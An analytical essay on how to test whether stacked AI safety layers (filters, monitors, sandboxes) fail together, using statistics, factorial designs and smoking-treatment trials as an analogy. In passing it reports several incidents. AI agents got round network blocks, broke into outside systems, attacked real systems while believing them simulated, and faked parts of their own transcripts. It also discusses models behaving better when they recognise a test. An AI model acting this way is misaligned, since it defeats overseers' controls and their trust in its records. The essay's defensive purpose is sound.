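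In preliminary replays, OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. As with the earlier replay of its new monitoring, engineers chose and ran these tests knowing what had happened. A replay also cannot show how a model would have responded to being blocked. In Anthropic's limited reruns, Mythos 5 often tried to get round a block, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack.

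### What incident records leave out

Suppose a developer reports ten incidents in which both of its safety layers failed. There might have been 1,000 attacks, with each layer missing 100 and the two failing independently. Or there might have been 100 attacks, with both layers missing the same ten. The developer would report ten incidents in either case, even though the layers together missed 1% of attacks in the first and 10% in the second.

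The number of threats is hard to determine even from a large archive. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, or one in 69 million of the transcripts it eventually scanned. Most of the scanned runs gave Claude neither a reason to attack anybody nor an open connection, so a failure rate should be calculated only from the runs that had both, and there must be far fewer of those.

When a safety measure works, people outside the company usually don't hear about it. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found another way. The public knows about the block only because the later attempt succeeded. If the controls had permanently stopped a thousand other agents, no incident report would have included those cases.

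A record of a safety layer working once can make the layer look more reliable than it is. Anthropic's research model stopped by itself, but when Anthropic reran it from the point at which it had stopped, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the reruns. Someone reading a simple incident log would have credited the model's training with a success that was mostly luck.

Companies also choose what others may examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 7 to 13 July. METR says the formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions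 was removed, except where its report notes otherwise.

Some failures stay unpublished because nobody knows about them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* recounts that Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed the January incident, which came to light only in August. The cause assigned to a failure can also change. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed.

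### Logs that would turn incidents into tests

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active during an incident. That is a start, but measuring how layers fail together would take a fuller record:

- every run or request, including uneventful ones, with a note of whether it contained anything to stop;
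- the version and settings of each layer, and whether it was on;
- each layer's verdict on each case, including cases that another layer had already stopped;
- the time of each alert, who read it and what they did;
- the outcome, as judged by someone who has not seen the layers' verdicts;
- any component, supplier or assumption that several layers shared.

Records of how the monitor would have scored requests that the filter blocked are the least common in practice and the most valuable. They are rare because a system normally discards a request once the filter blocks it. If the monitor scores a copy of the blocked request, the developer can record failures of a single layer, as a nuclear plant does in its scheduled tests, and calculate how often the layers miss the same case.

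Logs need protection from whatever causes the incident. METR found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in small and obvious experiments. Many transcripts had gaps, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. There was so much material that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, and agents running that model had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the agents doing this analysis lied, but says it could not rule this out. A record that agents cannot write to, and a checker with no connection to the incident, would avoid both problems.

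### How much a clean record proves

A developer with good logs may be able to report no failures at all. If a stack's true failure rate is p, and n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester working at 95% confidence rules out any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

300 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one failure occurs.

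The formula fails if the trials are not independent. A tester who tries 100 small variations on each of 300 attacks has run 30,000 trials, but if the variations of an attack nearly always succeed or fail together, the results provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials would. Agents that share a message board are not independent either, since one discovery can make hundreds of otherwise safe runs unsafe. The count also applies only to the version tested, so a developer who updates the model after 20,000 clean trials cannot assume that 10,000 more will bring the total to 30,000.

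The independence claim would offer a tempting shortcut. If two layers failed independently, a tester could show with 300 clean trials each that neither misses more than 1% of attacks, multiply the results, and claim a joint miss rate of about one in 10,000 after only 600 trials. Checking the pair directly saves less. Suppose the filter does miss 1% of attacks. To show that the monitor misses at most 1% of what gets past the filter, the tester needs 300 filter misses, and collecting them takes about 30,000 attacks. (There is still some saving if the second layer is a human reviewer, who has to look at only 300 cases.)

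Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing could not practically show that critical aircraft software was reliable enough. Regulators wanted it to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. They argued that combining several less reliable programs would not avoid the problem, because the combined figure would depend on the programs failing independently, and an experiment precise enough to confirm independence at such low rates would take as long as testing the whole system.

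Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean record should lead one to expect. If a system has run for t hours without failing, and the observer began with no reason to favour any failure rate over another, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t/(t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. Someone who wants to be confident of a billion failure-free hours after a test of a few thousand must have been nearly that confident before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini found that other sources of confidence, including good development practice, diverse programs and mathematical proof, could not make up the difference. They advised against designs that need a level of reliability nobody can demonstrate.

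Requests arrive quickly, which gives AI developers one advantage over aircraft makers. A popular service could handle three billion requests long before an aircraft could fly for three billion hours. But a request counts as a trial only if it could have caused the harm in question and somebody reliably checks whether it did. Few requests could cause the most severe harms, and the developer will probably replace the model before enough of them arrive.

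## Choosing which trials to run

A stack of five layers has 26 combinations of two or more layers, ten of them pairs. Each combination could face several kinds of attacker, and the developer would have to repeat the trials for every new model. That is too many trials to run, so someone has to choose among them.

A trial is more useful if rival hypotheses predict different results, the result could change what the developer builds or releases, a false claim would probably fail it, and it is cheap to run. Many respectable trials do badly by these standards. For example, testing each layer separately on more and more attacks gives the same figures whether or not the layers fail on the same attacks.

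### What a result is worth

Decision theorists put a price on a trial by calculating its *expected value of information*, which is

expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost of the best choice after seeing the result.

Suppose a developer with a filter and a monitor can either release a model now or first spend $2 million on a third layer. The developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the two layers fail independently, in which case releasing now would do no harm, and a 30% chance that their misses overlap heavily, in which case it would cause $10 million of harm that the third layer would prevent. The expected cost of releasing now is 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million, so without further evidence the developer should pay $2 million for the third layer. A developer who knew whether the misses overlapped would buy the layer only if they did, at an expected cost of 0.3 × $2 million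 = $0.6 million. A trial can therefore be worth at most $1.4 million, the difference between $2 million and $0.6 million.

| Trial | Alarm if the layers overlap | Alarm if they are independent | Value | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer separately, on 10,000 attacks | 5% | 5% | Nothing | $100,000 |
| The monitor, on 30 attacks that the filter missed | 96% | 2.6% | $1.27 million | $20,000 |
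| A month of attacks by a professional team | 99% | 1% | $1.36 million | $500,000 |

The value in the second row comes from the average cost in each case. If the layers overlap, the developer usually gets an alarm and spends $2 million, but 4% of the time there is no alarm and the harm costs $10 million, so the average cost is $2.32 million. If the layers are independent, a false alarm leads the developer to buy an unnecessary layer 2.6% of the time, so the average cost is $52,000. The expected cost with the trial is 0.3 × 2.32 + 0.7 × 0.052 = $0.73 million, which is $1.27 million less than without it.

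The professional team gives slightly better information but costs 25 times as much. It would not be worth hiring after a successful 30-case trial either, because the chance of heavy overlap would then be 1.7%. That leaves an expected loss of $173,000, which is less than the $500,000 the team costs.

These conclusions depend on the figures used. A developer who was already 90% sure of the overlap would build the third layer even if the 30-case trial raised no alarm, so the trial would be worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing if the harm would cost $1 billion, because a remaining 1.7% chance of overlap would mean an expected loss of $17 million, far more than the price of the third layer. The professional team's trial could not change the decision either, since it would leave a chance of about 0.4% and the developer would need one below 0.2% to skip the layer. When the possible harm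 is that large, it makes more sense to build the layer and spend the testing budget on finding out whether it works. The harm should also include what other people would suffer, because a company that counts only its own losses will run too few trials.

### Thirty attacks that the filter missed

A regulator might not accept the developer's 70% and 30%. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a standard of evidence that doesn't need such starting probabilities. In her view, a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe test*, one it would probably have failed if it were false. A thousand harmless prompts are not a severe test of a stack, because a stack that blocked nothing would also pass.

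The 30-case trial in the table is severe as well as cheap. The tester collects 30 attacks that layer A missed and runs layer B on them. If B normally misses 10% of attacks, independence predicts about three misses. If A also misses 10% and the correlation is 0.3, B's conditional miss rate is 37%, which predicts about 11. The chance of exactly k misses among n cases, each missed with probability p, is

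(number of ways to choose k cases from n) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Adding up these chances shows how often each possible cut-off would lead the tester astray.

| Reject independence at | False alarms if independent | Overlap detected if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more misses | 17.5% | 99.6% |
| 6 or more | 7.3% | 98.6% |
| 7 or more | 2.6% | 96.3% |
| 8 or more | 0.8% | 91.6% |

Seven misses is a sensible cut-off, but a count of six or seven is weak evidence either way, because seven misses are only 2.6 times as likely with the correlation as with independence.

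A pass is also only limited evidence of independence. Suppose B misses three of the 30, exactly as independence predicts. If its conditional miss rate were 37%, the chance of more than three misses would be 99.9%, so the claim that the rate is below 37% has passed a severe test. If the rate were 20%, that chance would be 88%, so the claim that it is below 20% has passed a fairly severe test. If the rate were 10%, the chance would be only 35%, so the claim that it is below 10% has barely been tested. The trial can rule out gross overlap but can't establish independence, and it would fail to detect a doubling of B's miss rate to 20% about three times in five.

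B's usual miss rate also has to be right. If B actually misses 15% of all attacks, it will miss seven or more of the 30 cases about 15% of the time even if the layers are independent. The tester can guard against this by mixing in attacks that A caught and not telling the graders which are which. The 30 cases also need to be different attacks, not rewordings of one.

Gross overlap is worth looking for because it has been found in practice. In Yang's study, the Haiku judge normally missed 10.5% of harmful actions but missed 49% of those that Opus missed. A trial with 30 of Opus's misses would have detected this overlap more than 99% of the time.

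### Deciding which layers to switch off

With larger stacks, testers must choose which layers to run together. Removing one layer at a time from a stack of five takes six configurations, the full stack and five with one layer missing. That is enough for a developer who only wants to know what happens if any one layer breaks. But if two layers stop the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, and the tester might conclude that neither is needed.

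A full factorial trial avoids this by running all 2⁵ = 32 on-off combinations. Each layer is on in half the combinations and off in the other half, so every case helps to measure every layer, and the trial needs fewer cases than separate experiments would. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST)*, the plan for a trial of five ways of helping people with HIV stay in treatment, estimated that a factorial design would need 512 participants and five separate experiments would need 2,560.

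Testing half of the combinations may be enough. In a *half-fraction*, the tester sets four layers freely and sets the fifth so that the number of layers switched off is always even. This leaves 16 combinations, from which the tester can still estimate the effect of each layer and all ten pairwise interactions. According to *Fractional factorial designs*, a textbook chapter, half of a full five-factor experiment goes into measuring interactions among three or more factors, which is probably wasteful. SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure*, a software manual, lists the 16 runs for a chemical reactor with five settings. *The Effectiveness of Web-Based Tailored Smoking Cessation Interventions on the Quitting Process* describes how researchers at the University of Michigan used a design of the same size to study five parts of an online programme for smokers.

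In a half-fraction with five layers, each pairwise interaction is mixed up with the three-way interaction of the other three layers. If the filter and the monitor seem to interact, the real cause could be an interaction among the sandbox, the model's training and the reviewer. The tester has to assume that three-way interactions are negligible. A smaller design with four factors in eight runs is riskier because, as the US standards institute NIST explains, pairwise interactions are mixed up with one another.

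For safety layers, even the half-fraction's assumption is doubtful. Suppose any one of five layers is enough to stop every attack, so attacks succeed only when all five are off. The half-fraction that includes the full stack contains only combinations with an odd number of layers on, so it never tests the unprotected model. The tester would see no successful attacks in any of the 16 combinations and would learn nothing about what any layer does.

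A common cause breaks the assumption less severely. In the beta-factor example, each layer misses 10% of attacks and each pair misses 1.81%. Someone who measured every layer and every pair, and assumed that nothing else mattered, would predict that all three layers together miss 0.59%. They miss 1.07%, nearly twice as many. The half-fraction is therefore a good way to screen many layers with fewer trials, but the final stack, and any simpler stack the developer might fall back on, need their own trials.

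A factorial trial of the independence claim should compare ratios of attack success rates, not differences in percentage points. If two independent layers each stop nine attacks in ten, the first cuts the success rate from 100% to 10%, and the second cuts it from 10% to 1%. The second cut is only a tenth as large in percentage points, which looks like interference, but each layer divides the success rate by ten whether or not the other is on, so the ratios show no interaction.

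### Broken layers, early stopping and live attackers

A layer in service can fail without anyone knowing. A monitor may keep running but stop sending alerts, or a sandbox may have a connection that nobody knows about. Switching a layer off cleanly, with everyone informed, does not reproduce such faults. A tester who wants to know how the rest of the stack would perform should create them on purpose and not tell the staff on duty. Before Anthropic's four incidents, for instance, the company and its evaluator could have connected a test machine to an imitation internet to see whether anyone noticed that the exercise was not sealed off. This kind of trial is right when people are among the layers, or when several layers rely on the same assumption. The attacks must be harmless imitations, because the layer that would normally stop them may be the broken one.

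If each case is expensive, a tester may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they seem significant produces too many false alarms. A standard test with a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 14% if the tester applies it five times as the data accumulate. The statistician Abraham Wald published a method that avoids this problem in the 1940s. For the 30-case test, each miss adds 1.31 to a running score and each catch subtracts 0.36. These changes are the logarithms of the outcome's probability with a correlation of 0.3 divided by its probability with independence. The tester rejects independence if the score reaches 3.6 and ends the trial without rejecting it if the score falls to −3.2. Three misses or nine catches in a row would end the trial. The error rates are about the same as with 30 cases, but the trial needs only about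 half as many on average.

Stopping a trial early suits trials in which a human expert spends hours on each case. It is less suitable when the developer needs an accurate miss rate, because a trial that stops after an unusually high number of chance misses will tend to overestimate the rate.

Testing a worst-case claim requires adaptive attackers, but they are expensive and should usually come last. If 30 recorded attacks already show that two layers miss the same attacks, a developer doesn't need to pay a professional team to discover it. If the layers pass that test, it is only weak evidence that they would stop someone trying to beat them both, as McKenzie and colleagues' experiments showed. A trial with adaptive attackers should count attackers rather than attempts. To support the claim that fewer than one team in ten can get through, a developer would have to hire 29 teams and see them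 all fail. A trial with three or four teams is often worth running because it can refute the claim, but it can do little to confirm it.

### How researchers screened treatments for smoking

For more than a decade, a group of American researchers has chosen trials in roughly this way to help people stop smoking. Smoking treatments are also stacks, combining nicotine patches, gum and counselling. Most trials compare one package with another, so they cannot show which parts work, or which parts work together. The group followed the *multiphase optimization strategy*, an approach borrowed from engineering, in which researchers first screen many components in factorial experiments and then test the best ones as a package. *Enhancing the effectiveness of smoking treatment research* (Baker, Collins and colleagues, 2016) describes three screening experiments that covered 15 components in total.

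In one of them, Piper, Fiore and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying effective intervention components for smoking cessation*, recruited 637 smokers at 11 clinics in Wisconsin. They tested six components:

- nicotine patches for the three weeks before the quit date;
- nicotine gum for the same three weeks;
- counselling before the quit date;
- intensive counselling in person around the quit date;
- intensive counselling by phone around the quit date;
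- 16 weeks of patches and gum after quitting instead of eight.

Six components can be combined in 64 ways, and the researchers used 32 of them. Only about 20 people received each combination, but about 320 received each component and about 320 did not. The main outcome was whether people said they had not smoked for seven days when asked 16 weeks after the quit date.

Averaged over the other treatments, only counselling before the quit date made a clear difference, raising the share who had stopped from 30.9% to 38.2%. But five pairs of treatments interacted. Patches before quitting worked better when combined with intensive counselling, whether in person or by phone, and gum before quitting worked better with in-person counselling. Phone counselling worked less well when combined with in-person counselling or with counselling before the quit date. Piper and colleagues suggest that the phone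 and in-person sessions repeated the same material, or that having both was a burden.

The result for gum shows why the design mattered. Of those who had neither early gum nor intensive counselling in person, 36% had stopped smoking. With only one of the two, the figure was 31.1% or 29.1%, depending on which. With both, it was 42.8%. A researcher who added one component at a time to the basic treatment would probably have thrown both away. (The experiment was not large enough to test the differences between individual groups, so these four figures are suggestive only.)

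Piper and colleagues tested 21 effects at 16 weeks, six for single components and 15 for pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, about one should look real by chance. They found six that looked real. Chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one in 1,000 such experiments, but the experiment cannot show which of the six might be due to chance. Baker and colleagues therefore use screening to generate hypotheses and a later trial to confirm them. Kimber and Sideropoulos, in *E‐cigarette support for smoking cessation*, are equally cautious about an interaction between text messages and advice on flavours, because they had not predicted it.

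The later trial, *A randomized controlled trial of an optimized smoking treatment* (Piper, Cook and colleagues, 2018), gave 623 smokers either a package based on the screening or usual care. After 26 weeks, the odds of having stopped, as confirmed by a breath test, were 2.94 times as high with the package. This result confirmed a risky prediction and supports the claim that the package works, but it is weaker evidence for the strategy that produced the package. The package included 26 weeks of medication and 11 counselling sessions, while usual care included eight weeks of patches and ten minutes of counselling, so the package might have done better even if the researchers had guessed which parts to include. A trial of the strategy would compare the package with one that experts had designed without screening. The package also included both phone and in-person counselling, which had worked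 badly together around the quit date, and a comparison of whole packages cannot show whether the phone sessions helped.

More recent results are less encouraging. Piper, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing smoking cessation pharmacotherapy and counseling for adult primary care patients*, tested four factors in all 16 combinations: the type of medication, how long people took it before quitting, how long they took it afterwards, and the type of counselling. None had a clear effect of its own. Among people using patches and lozenges, counselling made no significant difference, whether or not they had started the medication early. The first experiment, by contrast, had found that early nicotine and counselling each made the other more effective. The comparison is not exact, because the treatments differed and the researchers ran out of money after 496 of the planned 608 participants.

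They did find a three-way interaction among the type of medication, the time before quitting and the counselling. One such result in 15 tests could easily be chance. But if it is real, the researchers could not have distinguished it, in a half-fraction of eight combinations, from the effect of taking medication for longer after quitting, and they might have recommended longer treatment. This trial also ended early for budget reasons. That made it less sensitive but should not have biased it, since the decision to stop did not depend on the results.

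AI developers can run a thousand cases through 32 combinations of layers in a day, while the first smoking experiment took over three years. Developers could therefore run every combination much more often than these researchers could, and they have less excuse for relying on assumptions about interactions. However, they also have to deal with people who try to defeat the safety measures, a problem the researchers didn't have with smokers who wanted to quit.

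### Committing to a result in advance

A prediction is of little use if its author can change the numbers later. Medical researchers register a trial before it starts, by filing its plan and main outcome on a public site. A good registration for a trial of safety layers would include the six blanks, the cut-off, and the rules for stopping and for excluding cases. A developer who does not want to reveal the plan to attackers could publish a cryptographic hash of it and use the hash later to prove that the plan had not changed.

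Registration makes later changes visible but doesn't prevent them. In a footnote on the first smoking experiment, Piper and colleagues report that they changed how they designated their outcomes after registration because reviewers recommended it. The change may well have been an improvement, and readers can judge for themselves because the researchers disclosed it.

The registered trial should also be able to refute the hypothesis. Sohail and Haider wrote down five hypotheses before testing their business agent, including one that disabling an individual safety layer would increase the kind of failure that layer was meant to prevent. Their software had a separate switch for each of three layers, but they only switched all three together and left the single-switch runs for future work. They still marked the hypothesis as confirmed. If they had specified in advance that the single-switch runs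 were the test of this hypothesis, the correct entry would have been "not tested". To their credit, they report that the system completed more tasks with its safety layers on than they had expected.

A claim's author and someone who doubts it should set the refutation condition together. Knight and Leveson spent years arguing with their critics over whether the students had really done N-version programming. If both sides had agreed beforehand on the programmers, the process and the number of joint failures that would settle the question, the critics would have had to raise their objections before seeing the data. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration. It doesn't always produce agreement, but it leaves fewer objections to raise once the results are in.

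Developers need to publish failed predictions as much as successful ones. If 20 developers each test a pair of layers whose misses overlap heavily, the 30-case test will detect the overlap in each pair 96% of the time, but the chance that at least one pair passes by luck is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. If developers publish only passes, readers may well see a single success and none of the 19 failures. The same problem arises when one company keeps adding useless layers and retesting. After five attempts, it has an 18% chance of having passed at least once by luck.

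A developer needs a rule for when to give up a claim instead of adding a layer. A trial that refutes a sufficiency claim shows it is false for the stack tested, and adding a layer makes a new stack. A claim about the new stack needs a new prediction and new attacks, because engineers have usually designed the extra layer around the attacks that got through. Lakatos would have called the repair progressive only if such a prediction came true.

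Sometimes the results show that adding another layer of the same kind cannot work. If a common cause lets 1% of attacks past every layer and the target is 0.1%, the developer must remove the cause, find a layer that it does not affect, or drop the claim. The developer could also reasonably decide in advance that after two failed repairs it will stop claiming that its safety measures are sufficient and restrict what the model can do. The number two is arbitrary, but setting the limit before the first failure makes it harder for the developer to justify a third repair.

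### Whether results carry over to stronger models

The most serious objection to the rules in this section is that the trials use today's models, while the worst dangers may come from later ones. A stack that contains a model of modest ability may not contain one that can find flaws in the stack. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. A developer could therefore follow every rule and still have good evidence only about how the stack handles today's models under test.

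The objection is stronger for some layers than for others. Sohail and Haider distinguish checks that ordinary code enforces, such as hiding actions the user may not perform, from those that depend on how a model behaves. The code-enforced checks intercepted everything they were meant to, and Sohail and Haider compare repeating such a trial to running a type checker twice on the same program. When they replaced one OpenAI model with another, their safety layers worked as before. Such code will plausibly work as well with a stronger model as with a weak one, provided it has no flaw the stronger model could exploit. OpenAI also used software to isolate its agents, but the isolation held only until the agents found a service they could all use.

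Sohail and Haider also argue that success with a small, cheap model is stronger evidence than success with a good one, because it shows that safety comes from the architecture. This is right for careless mistakes, since a weak model makes more of them and so tests the layers more severely. But success with a good model is stronger evidence that the layers prevent deliberate evasion, because a model that cannot plan an escape does not severely test whether they would contain a model that can.

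Testers can partly avoid the problem of models recognising tests. They can run a filter or monitor on recorded attacks, so that it does not matter whether the attacking model would recognise the test, although a monitor that is itself a language model may do so. When a trial requires the model to act, testers can compare its behaviour in staged cases with its behaviour in cases copied closely from real use. If the two differ greatly, the staged results should not count towards a claim about deployment. A model that suspects a test also does not always behave better. Mythos 5, for example, attacked real systems while reasoning that they were simulated.

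A developer can also simulate stronger attackers by giving today's attackers advantages, such as full documentation of the layers, many more attempts, or help from human experts. Or it can weaken the defence by using last year's monitor to watch this year's model. If the monitor does much worse than it did on last year's model, the developer has some idea of what to expect when attackers improve faster than monitors. Both methods are only approximate, because a stronger model might find attacks that no present attacker would think of, even with help.

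The rest of the objection is a reason to limit claims, which developers can do by stating what each claim covers. A developer might limit a claim to one version of the model and its safety layers, against attackers no more capable than those in the trial, and have it expire after six months or when any of these changes. The developer would then have to test again or stop relying on the claim. This prevents the most tempting mistake, which is to treat a good result for one model as evidence for the next because nobody has repeated the trial.

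The developer can also use the trend across past models to predict the next result. Suppose a monitor missed 12% of the attacks that got past the filter with one generation of models, 18% with the next and 27% with the one after. Each figure is one and a half times the last, so the developer might predict about 40% for the coming generation and register a range of 30% to 50%. If the stack meets its target only while this conditional miss rate is below 30%, the developer has a warning before training begins and can start work on a better monitor. Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and abilities may jump, so the prediction does not replace a trial on the new model. That trial would test the trend as well as the stack. A result far outside the range, even a better one, would mean that results from older models no longer reliably predict results for newer ones, and any claim that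 relied on them should expire immediately.
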